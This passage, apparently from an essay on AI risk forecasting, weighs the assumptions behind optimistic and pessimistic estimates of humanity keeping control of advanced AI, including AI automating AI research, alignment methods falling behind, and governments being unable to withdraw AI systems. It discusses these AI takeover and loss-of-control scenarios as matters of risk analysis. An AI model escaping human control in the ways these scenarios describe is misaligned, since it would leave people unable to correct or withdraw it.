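For their range, the defenders assume that faster AI research either runs into limits or doesn't quickly turn into power over the world. They also assume that governments can still withdraw AI systems after decades of relying on them, and that dangerous failures keep showing up while they are small. Slow adoption supports these assumptions only in part. Figures near 80% also require the yearly risk to stay below 1% through the arrival of AI that can outperform professionals, which most experts expect at some point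 this century. Nobody has evidence strong enough to show that the risk will stay that low.

The critics' range assumes that AI will take over most of AI research, including the judgement it still lacks, that alignment methods won't keep up, and that no agreement or law will provide enough time to change this. A figure near 10% also requires competition and failed repairs to be serious threats even without a runaway. A short timeline for superhuman AI isn't enough to justify that figure.

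For 2030, defenders can reasonably put the probability of muddling through as high as 95%, because slow dangers have little time to develop and even rapid progress leaves some chance of keeping control. Critics who accept the AI Futures Project's timelines can defend about 50–75%. Christiano's estimate for a race at full speed implies about 50% or lower.
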